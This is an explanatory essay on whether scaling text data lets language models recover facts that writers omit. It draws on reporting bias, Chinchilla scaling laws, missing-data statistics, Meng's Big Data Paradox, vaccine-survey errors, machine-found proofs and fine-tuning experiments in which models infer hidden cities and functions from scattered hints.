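# Can scaling data recover information filtered out of text?

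## What written text leaves out and what scaling claims say

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that people have written, and people write down only part of what they know. Researchers disagree about whether a model can recover the rest by training on more data. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), a study of what caption writers omit, gives the example of a photo of 37 people standing behind a field, posted with the caption "at the game today!" The caption leaves out how many people there are and where they stand, since friends mostly want to know where the writer is.

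A reader who had never seen a photograph, but had read several billion captions, could learn a fair amount about how number words are used, such as that "three" comes after "two" and that number words go with plural nouns. The reader would not learn how many people usually stand behind a field, because almost nobody writes that down, and might even learn something false. If "two dogs" appears far more often than "nine dogs", that is partly because pairs of dogs are more common and partly because people don't bother to count to nine, and the reader can't separate these causes using captions alone. This gap between how often something is true and how often people mention it is called *reporting bias*. Another billion captions by the same sort of people would have the same bias. Other writing might contain indirect evidence, such as a league's attendance figures or a complaint about the car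 park, and anyone who hopes to recover the missing number from text has to rely on *traces* like these.

### What keeps facts out of text

A *filter* is any process that determines which facts about the world people write down, and how often. Some filters are social, because people leave out what is too obvious, impolite or private to say. For example, people describing a hotel stay don't mention that the floor held their weight. Other filters are perceptual, because people struggle to describe some of what they see or feel. Most adults can tell coffee from tea by smell, but hardly any could describe the difference well enough for someone who had smelled neither to tell them apart. Skills that people have but cannot explain, which Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins studied as *tacit knowledge*, are often hard to write down for the same reason. Still other filters are institutional, because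 organisations choose what to bill, publish or record. A clinic records the procedure it charges for, but may not record the fifteen minutes a nurse spent calming the patient.

One omission can have several causes. Kamath and colleagues report that the makers of COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, told their caption writers not to describe what might have happened before or after the picture. Most writers would have left this out anyway. Few people captioning a photo of a boy throwing a ball add that the ball will come down. Dropping the instruction would therefore remove the institutional cause of the omission but not the social one.

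Aeon's *Holes in the web*, an essay on knowledge missing from the internet, describes a more complicated case. For centuries the Neeruganti community managed the linked lakes that supplied Bengaluru, in southern India, controlling the flow, clearing the channels and advising farmers on which crops the year's rain would support. Dams and borewells then sidelined them. People restoring the lakes now ask the community's elders for advice, but the elders' knowledge is oral, exists only in their own language and has long lacked official standing. Any one of these would have reduced how much was written down. Language matters even where people do write. According to the essay, Hindi speakers make up about 7.5 per cent of the world's population, but Hindi makes up only 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training.

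The reason information was left out of a text limits how it can be recovered. A caption writer can count the people in a picture if somebody asks. Asking helps less with the smell of coffee, which is hard to describe, and it doesn't help once the last person who knew the answer has died. An architect in the same essay missed the chance to learn how to make one type of limestone-based brick because the last person who knew had died.

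### Predicting the next word

Developers first split their training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token the writer actually used slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. At this stage, the model is corrected only against the writer's next token, and nobody marks statements as true or false.

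The score is called the *loss*. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of one. Let *P* be the distribution of text, *x* the tokens so far and *y* the next one. Training looks for a function *f*, from *x* to probabilities, that minimizes the average of −log *f*(*x*)<sub>*y*</sub> over *P*. The world affects this average only through *P*, which depends on what people chose to write. After "at the", a model lowers its loss by expecting "game", "beach" or "airport" in the proportions in which people write them, and the number of people who were there doesn't affect the loss.

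### The scaling law of 2022

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters or so, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with this equation:

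L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants the team estimated from its runs: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N is the penalty for limited size, since even the best model with N parameters falls short of an ideal predictor. The term with D is the penalty for training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps. As N and D grow, both terms shrink towards zero and the predicted loss approaches E.

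Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed computing budget, which is roughly proportional to N times D, between model size (N) and the amount of training text (D). Advice from 2020 was to spend a tenfold increase in budget on a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computing budget as Gopher, which is four times its size, and scored higher on a wide range of tests.

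E is the important term for the question of missing knowledge. In principle, it is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the distribution of text exactly, and the paper identifies it with the "entropy of natural text". Such a predictor would still often be wrong, because writers have choices. Even perfect knowledge of English can't determine whether the next caption will be about a game or a beach. *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate* (2016) gives the usual estimate of this remaining uncertainty as about one bit per character, equivalent to a fair coin flip for each character. A loss of 1.69 per token is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

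The number is a fragile extrapolation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph, refitted the same equation and got an E of about 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and the original paper had also rounded its exponents enough to make the predictions inaccurate. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a model of Chinchilla's size and data a loss of about 1.97. E accounts for 1.82 of that, and limited model size and limited text add roughly 0.08 each. Unlimited text of the same kind would remove only the 0.08 due to limited text.

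A model whose loss came close to E would have learned to reproduce the text's omissions along with its content. If caption writers never gave a head count, the ideal predictor of captions would never give one either, and its loss would be exactly E. Rare mentions hardly change this. Suppose a *vision-language model*, which trains on images paired with text, is given ten-token captions, and one caption in a thousand states how many people are in the picture. If being able to count would reduce the loss on the number word by 3 units, the average reduction would be 0.0003 per token, far too small to notice in a fitted curve. A model near E may still have learned many things that its training text omits, because it may have needed them to predict well, but its loss doesn't show whether it has.

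Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text" in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. Projections lose information, which is why *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, compares training records to shadows. A solid block and an empty paper cup can cast the same shadows, so even a perfect description of the shadows would not reveal which object cast them.

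The 2022 formula is now out of date. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and developers now go far past that ratio because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the equation and found that its predictions got worse the further they went beyond the computing power of the runs used to fit it. Later laws, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) surveys, also cover data quality, accuracy on particular tasks, and images, but any law fitted to the loss on text still predicts only that loss.

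### From lower loss to general ability

A *scaling claim* goes further than a scaling law. It is a forecast that more data, size and computing power will bring some stated ability. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made one in his February 2025 post *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data, and that the gains are continuous and predictable. His earlier post *The Intelligence Age*, quoted by Lockwood, credits humanity with an algorithm that could learn "any distribution of data", or really the underlying "rules" behind it. Going from the distribution to the rules is a large step. Learning the distribution of text brings the loss down to E, but the rules that produced the text belong to the world, on the other side of the filter, and whether a model can learn them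 is disputed.

### Three senses of "more data"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "data" to mean different things. *Same-source data* has passed through the same filter as the existing data. If a dataset contains a billion image captions from the web, another billion web captions are same-source data. So are captions that a model writes after training on the first billion, unless something outside the model checks them against the pictures.

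*Elicited data* is data people produce when asked for information they usually leave out. A developer who pays people to caption photographs and tells them to count what they see will get captions with specific numbers, such as 37. This works only if the people asked know the answer and can put it into words, and if the developer has noticed what is missing.

*New-channel data* is data that never passed through writing, such as the photograph itself, a count from the turnstile, a sensor reading or the result of an experiment that a model ran. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses a language model to study records of experts' decisions and spell out steps that the experts find hard to articulate. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) makes a similar division based on where knowledge is held. A model can get some knowledge only by questioning experts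 who have never written it down, while knowledge that nobody has yet can come only from an experiment.

Recorded conversation avoids the omissions that come from the habits of writing, but speakers also skip the obvious, so a social filter remains. The meaning of "scaling" has changed too. Sutskever told Patel that companies had moved from scaling the prediction of existing text to scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how its attempts score. When the score comes from running a program or checking a measurement, the model receives information that no writer had to record. A forecast that more data will be enough could therefore hold for this kind of training even if it fails for another crawl of the web.

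### Where researchers disagree

On one view, a model cannot recover knowledge that was never written down, however much text it is trained on. Jake Browning and Yann LeCun argued in 2022, as The Decoder reported, that language holds only a small part of human knowledge, and that language models would fall short "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue more narrowly that experts form their early judgements in spoken discussion, which models do not have access to. They accept that developers could add speech.

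Others think that the missing facts can be inferred from enough text. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote the text. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) had proposed a general version, in which a fixed method can correctly infer any fact about unchanging objective reality from enough texts.

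A third group cares more about the source of data than the amount. In conversation with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun estimated that a child's eyes deliver about 10^14 bytes in the first four years of life, roughly as much as all the text used to train a modern language model. The same number of bytes is not necessarily as easy to learn from, and LeCun grants in LeCun and Manyika (2026) that learning by prediction has proved much harder with video than with text. He can consistently expect little from more text and a great deal from video, because they are different kinds of data. Sutskever's 2023 argument contradicts only his expectation about text.

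## When more data can recover missing information, and when it cannot

Whether more data helps depends mainly on why some of it is missing. Survey statisticians and medical researchers were dealing with missing information long before language models existed, and their theory settles part of the dispute about text.

### Three kinds of missing data

Suppose a spreadsheet lists the colour of every banana in a city, but many of the colour cells are blank. If they are blank because coffee spilled on the printout, the colours are *missing completely at random*. The remaining rows are a fair sample, and more rows give a better estimate of how common each colour is.

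If one stallholder at a market records fewer banana colours than another, but each is as likely to record yellow as green, the colours are *missing at random*. A researcher can still find the overall share of yellow bananas by working out the share at each stall and weighting it by the number of bananas there. But if stallholders leave the colour blank because a banana is yellow, as expected, the colours are *missing not at random*, meaning that the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. Many omissions from text are of this kind, since people leave out details because those details are ordinary.

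In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. For one common type of inference, he required the missing data to be "missing at random" and the observed data to be "observed at random". *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) reviews his definitions and a related one, "missing completely at random".

Extra information can change the kind of missing data a researcher has. Doctors usually test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody linked to rheumatoid arthritis, only when a patient shows signs of the disease. Patients with high levels are therefore more likely to have a measurement on file. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* (Beaulieu-Jones, Lavage and colleagues, 2018) uses this as its example of data missing not at random. Suppose instead that doctors decide whether to test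 based only on the patient's joint pain, and record that pain. Among patients with equal pain, the decision to test doesn't depend on the antibody level, so the measurements within each group are a fair sample and the data is missing at random. Something similar could happen with text if other documents explain why writers left information out.

It is hard to know whether the explanation is complete. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) points out that the conditions that distinguish the kinds of missing data are not visible in the data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues add that nobody can prove the recorded values are a fair sample without measuring some of the unrecorded ones.

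Even data missing not at random is sometimes recoverable. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) describes a study in which some treated patients never reported their outcome, and the researchers accidentally deleted a few of the treatment entries. This data is missing not at random because whether an outcome is missing depends on treatment, which is itself sometimes missing. But the deletions were accidental, so the surviving entries still give the right share of treated patients. If treated patients' failure to report was unrelated to their outcomes, the complete rows also give the right recovery rate for that group. If 60% of patients received the treatment and 70% of those recovered, then 42% of all patients were both treated and recovered. The calculation would fail if treated patients who fared badly were less likely to report, and it might be impossible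 to detect this from the surviving rows.

### Three worlds that would produce the same text

A fact is *identifiable* from some data if any two worlds that differ on the fact would produce different distributions of that data. If two worlds would produce the same distribution of text, no model can tell them apart from that text, however large the model is or however much of the text it has.

In an example with invented numbers, 90% of the bananas people write about are yellow and 10% are green. Writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow bananas and 30% of the green ones. Yellow bananas with a stated colour then make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the total, and green ones make up 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030. About 77% of the colour mentions (0.030 out of 0.039) are therefore green, although only 10% of the bananas are green.

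More text gives a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. With 10,000 mentions of colour, the 95% margin of error around the 77% is about 0.8 percentage points, and with a million mentions it is about 0.08. A language model that assigned "green" a probability of 77% would correctly predict what people write.

The table shows three worlds that would all produce this text.

| Bananas that are yellow | Writers mention yellow | Writers mention green | Yellow in text | Green in text | No colour in text |
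|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 30% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 6% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 96.1% |
| 23% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 96.1% |

In the last world, 77% of bananas are green, and writers are equally likely to mention a banana's colour whether it is yellow or green. A model's loss would be the same in all three worlds. Any yellow share between 0.9% and 97% could produce these mentions, depending on how likely writers are to mention each colour.

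Someone who knows the mention rates can recover the true shares. Dividing 0.009 by 0.01 gives 0.9 for yellow, and dividing 0.030 by 0.30 gives 0.1 for green. Someone who knew only the ratio of the rates, that people are 30 times as likely to mention the color of a green banana as that of a yellow one, could divide 0.030 by 30 to get 0.001, compare that with 0.009, and still find nine yellow bananas for every green one.

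The rates, or their ratio, have to come from a source other than the colour mentions, such as photographs. A random sample of 500 photographed bananas would put the yellow share at about 90%, give or take 2.6 points, which no number of captions could do. Comparing photographs with their captions also shows what people tend to leave out. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm that learns from images with incomplete human labels and separates "what's in the image" from "what's worth saying". The algorithm had the images, so it did not need to recover the omissions from the labels alone.

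The other source is an assumption about why people speak. A natural one is that writers mention the rarer colour more readily, but this assumption is weak. It fits both a world where more than half of bananas are yellow and people remark on the green ones, and one where fewer than 23% are yellow and people remark on those. To recover the 90% figure, a researcher has to assume how strongly people favour the unusual, and in which direction.

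This argument covers only sentences that mention a particular banana's colour. A recipe might tell cooks to wait until the bananas turn yellow, and a grocer might complain that a delivery arrived green. People follow different habits when they write these other sentences, so two possible worlds that produce the same sentences of one kind may produce different sentences of another. A claim that text can't reveal a fact therefore has to specify which kind of text it covers.

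### What the data processing inequality rules out

A theorem called the *data processing inequality* can seem to settle the matter against recovery. It uses *mutual information*, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let W be the world, T the text and M a model trained on the text. If the model's only contact with the world is through the text, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T)

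A model trained only on text can't contain more information about the world than the text does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states this theorem in general form, and it applies however the model processes the text. Training the model on captions it wrote itself therefore can't add information about the world, but giving it photographs can, because they are another source.

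The inequality limits the total amount of information but does not specify which facts are lost, so it does not support the argument, sometimes made, that a model can't know what nobody wrote down. Suppose no document gives the attendance at a match, but one gives the stadium's capacity as 40,000 and another reports about 200 empty seats. The text then contains a good deal of information about the attendance, and a model can answer "about 39,800" without violating the inequality. However, a trillion tokens may contain an enormous amount of information about the world and still none about how many people stood behind one particular field.

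Weak reports can be useful when combined. Suppose witnesses answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. One witness supplies only about 0.03 bits of information about the answer. But if 101 witnesses make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is consistent with the inequality, because the cap applies to all the reports together. Experiments have tested whether language models combine scattered hints in a similar way.

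The witnesses must be independent. If all 101 read the same newspaper, they may be no more informative than one witness. If they share a bias and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding witnesses will make a wrong majority even more likely.

### How 2.3 million answers can be worth 400

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, derived a formula for how much a shared bias costs. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares the average in a sample with the true average in the population:

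error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population whose answers reached the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that answer was recorded. If supporters of one candidate are slightly less willing to answer, ρ differs slightly from zero. The formula rearranges the definition of the error, so it holds exactly for any sample, random or not.

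Meng applied this formula to support for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election, using a large survey in which Trump voters under-reported their choice. He estimated ρ at about −0.005, which most researchers would consider negligible. If 1% of eligible voters answer, or about 2.3 million people, and opinion is split almost evenly, then σ is 0.5 and the middle term is the square root of 99, or 9.95. Ignoring the sign, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points.

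A simple random sample of about 400 people would typically be off by the same amount as these 2.3 million answers. A researcher using the standard formula for random samples would expect a typical error of 0.03 points and be off by about 76 times that. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping the correlation ρ tiny. Among the 140 million or so people who voted in 2016, ρ would be roughly 0.00008. Without random sampling, even half the population may not be enough. If ρ is 0.05, answers from 115 million eligible voters give an estimate no more accurate than 400 random answers would.

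More data helps when it covers a larger share of the same population and ρ stays the same. Raising that share, f, from 1% to 10% in the election example would cut the error from 2.5 points to 0.75, and a complete census would remove it. But data from the same source often grows because more events happen and people write about the same fraction of them. In the banana example, f is 3.9%, σ is 0.3 and ρ is about −0.45, which gives an error of 67 points in the yellow share. Doubling both the bananas and the captions leaves all three numbers unchanged, so the error stays the same.

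The sample alone isn't enough to estimate ρ, because it contains no non-respondents to compare with the people who answered. Meng could estimate ρ only because the true election result was later known.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers could also check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against an outside count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, a 2021 paper by Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, compared three surveys with official first-dose figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

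| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | 4.2 points |

The official count was also imperfect, and a 5% error in it would mean that Delphi–Facebook could have overestimated uptake by 14 to 20 points. The smallest survey was still the most accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The team calculated that a week of Delphi–Facebook responses in April gave less information about national uptake than 10 random responses would have.

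Ipsos recruited people by postal address and gave internet access and tablets to those who had neither. Delphi–Facebook recruited through Facebook, and even after weighting, its sample under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. Statistical adjustment could have corrected part of this, as recording joint pain corrects the antibody data, but only if it covered everything that linked vaccination to answering the survey. Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May.

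In *Big data, big problems*, the Delphi–Facebook survey's operators replied to a draft of the paper (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. A steady bias largely cancels out in such comparisons. In most states, the survey's estimates over time had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the official series, where 1 means that the two series rank the dates identically. By early May the survey also ranked the states well. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that matching its rankings that summer would have required a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people, far more than 10.

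Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error had grown from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the speed of the campaign, but that its ranking of states matched the official one much better in May than in March, when the match was poor. Both sides can be right, because the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as the survey depends on the question. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern for overall uptake in India. A survey there with a median of 25,000 responses was off by an average of 37 percentage points, while one with 2,700 was off by 14.

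The point about comparisons also applies to the bananas. If the share of green bananas doubled to 20% and writers kept their habits, green would rise from 77% of colour mentions to 88%. A reader would greatly overestimate the share of green bananas but correctly infer that it had risen. Text may therefore be a better guide to differences between times and places than to absolute frequencies, as long as writers' habits stay the same.

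Meng's formula applies to real text only by analogy. It concerns the average of a quantity over a population that could in principle be listed. Nobody can list all the facts that people might have written down, so f has no clear value. Meng also assumes that recorded answers are accurate, but writers lie, joke and make up stories. They may describe a cup final in a million documents and a village match in none. A language model doesn't simply average what it reads. It predicts from context, and can learn that a botany textbook and a joke use colour words differently. The formula therefore can't be used to calculate how many random observations a web crawl is equivalent to. Its warning about size still applies, because a larger crawl doesn't reveal how strongly a fact's chance of being written down depends on the fact itself.

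### Results to derive and facts to observe

Some missing information follows from what people have already written, and enough computation will recover it. Mathematics is the clearest case. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof by a general-purpose reasoning model, which the company had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem.

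No text contained this result, and experts expected the opposite. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had made little progress probably because they believed the conjecture. A model that repeated the majority view in mathematicians' writing would have been wrong, much as a reader of banana captions would be. But the definitions of points and distances determine whether the conjecture is true, so the answer was identifiable from any text that stated the problem. The proof used known mathematical tools, according to Scientific American, although applying them to this kind of problem appears to be new.

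The model also needed a way to tell a good proof from a bad one. Mathematicians can check each step, and for some problems a program can do it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten further results on long-open problems, with certificates from the proof checker Lean. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question.

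A proof checker can confirm that an assumption is false even when a large literature relies on it. Hundreds of papers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long certain logic problems take to solve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the hypothesis false. By OpenAI's account, reported in Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean, a proof checker, the next day.

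These proofs don't violate the data processing inequality, because mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to use the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can read them. Breaking the code makes that information usable but adds nothing about plans the enemy never sent. An ideal reasoner would already know every consequence of what it knew, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* approaches this, among other problems, by asking how much computation reasoning requires.

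Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, *epiplexity*, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. One example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess without human games, using only the rules and extensive play against itself. An observer with unlimited computing power who had the rules and the training program would learn almost nothing more from AlphaZero's strategies, but they are new to any observer with limited computing power.

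One of the team's experiments combines facts a model can derive with facts it must observe. The team used a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all update by a fixed rule. They started with random rows of 32 cells, hid some of the cells, and trained a language model to predict the row four steps later. The model's loss fell to one bit per hidden cell. The model saw the later row one cell at a time and learned to use the cells it had seen to narrow down the hidden ones, which the program that generated the data never had to do. The computing power this required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. But no amount of computing could remove the remaining loss, because the hidden cells were random and the model could learn about them only from their effects.

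Facts about the world that could have been otherwise are like those hidden cells. Computation can show that any yellow share from 0.9% to 97% fits the banana captions, and that knowing the ratio of the mention rates would determine the true share. It can't choose among the worlds in the table, because all of them are consistent with the text. No program can check a guess, as Lean checks a proof, without data from actual bananas. Success at mathematics, however hard, is therefore poor evidence that a model can recover facts of this kind.

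Recovering many omitted facts takes both observation and calculation. An astronomer can work out the phase of the Moon over Bengaluru on any night in 1850, even if no one wrote it down, because other people's observations establish the Moon's orbit. But finding out whether clouds hid the Moon on a particular night would take some record that depended on the weather there, such as a rain gauge reading or a letter from someone who got lost in the dark.

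## How omitted facts can be inferred from other text

A letter about getting lost in the dark is evidence of clouds over Bengaluru that night, even if the writer never mentions the sky. On the most optimistic view of language models, text contains enough such evidence to reveal most of what people leave out, and learning to predict text forces a model to find it. Ilya Sutskever has made the best-known argument for this view.

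### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever set out the argument in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. He says text is a product of the world, since people write because of what they see, want and believe. To predict text very accurately, he argues, a model has to learn how these things shape what people write, as well as which words tend to go together. A model that predicts better has therefore learned more about the world, including things nobody stated.

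His example is a detective novel. On the last page the detective announces the culprit, and the next word is a name. The earlier pages contain the clues but not the answer, so a reader who has followed the plot will predict that word better than one who has only noticed which names come up often. He also described an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, which helped the network make those predictions.

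The process that turns the world into text includes the filter, so predicting captions well requires knowing about a crowd only as far as the crowd affects what the writer says.

A model can predict text well without knowing a fact about the world if people would write the same text whether or not that fact were true, as in the banana example. The detective novel avoids this problem because its author planted clues that point to one suspect, but people who caption photos have no reason to include clues about the size of a crowd.

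### What prediction rewards

Even if the text settles a fact, learning it may lower a model's loss very little, just as being able to count would barely lower its loss on captions. Solving the mystery in a novel helps the model predict one word, the culprit's name. Training corrects that prediction only once per book, while the word "said" appears thousands of times. A model with limited capacity will usually lower its loss more by learning common patterns.

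The argument is stronger when the same knowledge helps to predict many different texts. Working out who did what from scattered evidence also helps to predict court reports, family quarrels and history books. Hardly anyone writes that a thrown ball comes down, but gravity affects whether the next word is "caught", "bounced" or "landed" in many sentences. Knowing how many people were behind one field on one afternoon helps to predict almost no other text. Prediction therefore rewards a model for learning general rules that people leave unsaid much more than for learning particular facts.

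More text helps with rare clues. Sutskever told Huang that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and that things which are hard to learn from a few billion words may become easier with trillions. A clue that appears once in every billion words would reach a person about once in a lifetime, but it would appear about 10,000 times in ten trillion words of training data. Sutskever said that even visual information "slowly leaks in through text", and gave the similarity of colours as an example. He called the choice between text and images an "exchange rate". He also accepted that vision would add things that text doesn't capture, which is a more moderate position than the claim that text contains everything.

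He went further when he spoke to Patel the same month, arguing that a model that has learned from ordinary people might be able to work out what someone with far greater insight would do. Such insight would help a model infer more from the clues it has, but it would not supply missing ones. By November 2025 he was less confident about how well models use what they learn. He told Patel that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models do better on tests than in real use.

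### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can infer a fact from hints scattered across their training data. They were concerned that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave hints to it. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI models, which means they trained them further on a small, specialised dataset.

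In the main experiment, the dataset gave distances and compass directions between known cities and places identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". The team then asked the models what City 50337 was, without including examples from the dataset in the prompt or letting the models write out any reasoning.

Each model learned about five cities at once: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each had 5,045 training examples, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away so that no close neighbour would reveal the answer. One distance puts a city on a circle around the known one, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which is correct. But the team added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance. Paris and London are only about 340 km apart, so a model could not rely on two or three distances to distinguish them.

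None of the examples said that City 50337 was Paris, but GPT-3.5 still named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. When asked which of five foods people commonly eat there, with the wrong answers taken from nearby countries, the models gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. Nothing in the fine-tuning data was about food, so the models had to combine the identity of the city with what they already knew about it.

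The other four tasks used the same approach with more abstract facts.

| Task | What the training examples showed | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city a code stood for | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | Whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80% | All models preferred 80%, but the strength of the preference gave the true bias for 22 of 24 |
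| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with coded names | The formula for each | Right for most simple functions, with trouble on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions, with no names | Which two of five functions | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, against 50% for guessing |

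Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on four of the five tasks, leaving out Functions because it would have cost too much, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. On Coins, Mixture of functions and Parity, it was no better at the predictions it had trained on but was still better at answering questions about the hidden facts, so accurate prediction is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. The results support the hope that stronger models will infer more, but the researchers were cautious about attributing the improvement to size, because OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently.

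They also tried putting up to 200 of the examples directly into the prompt, again without letting the model write out its reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity. So the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the examples and combining them when asked.

The results depended on the choice of famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the team gave it distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Their training on famous places outweighed data that indicated a different place. This is a serious weakness for recovering omitted facts, because people write least about unremarkable places and events, and a model would have to choose these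 over famous alternatives.

The team judged this kind of inference unreliable. Results varied considerably between runs and depended on the wording of the question, and the team thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything complicated enough to be dangerous. The datasets were also unusually clean, with thousands of examples about a few hidden facts and, in most tasks, a consistent code name for each. In a web crawl, hints are mixed with irrelevant documents, though the team noted that the variety of real text might also help inference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between a clean dataset and a web crawl is still relevant to newer models.

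### What changed inside the models

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning produces these results. The team repeated the Locations and Functions tasks, among others, on Gemma 3 12B, a model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They fine-tuned it by training an *adapter*, a small add-on that adjusts the model's internal activity.

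In the tasks they analysed, the adapter pushed that activity in almost the same direction whatever the text was about. It had in effect learned a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that moves the model towards one concept. The team then trained steering vectors without an adapter, and on most tasks these worked as well or better. They hypothesise that the model already had an internal representation of, say, Tokyo, connected to the rest of what it had learned about the city, and that training steered it there whenever the code name appeared. That would explain how a model can answer a question about food after training only on distances.

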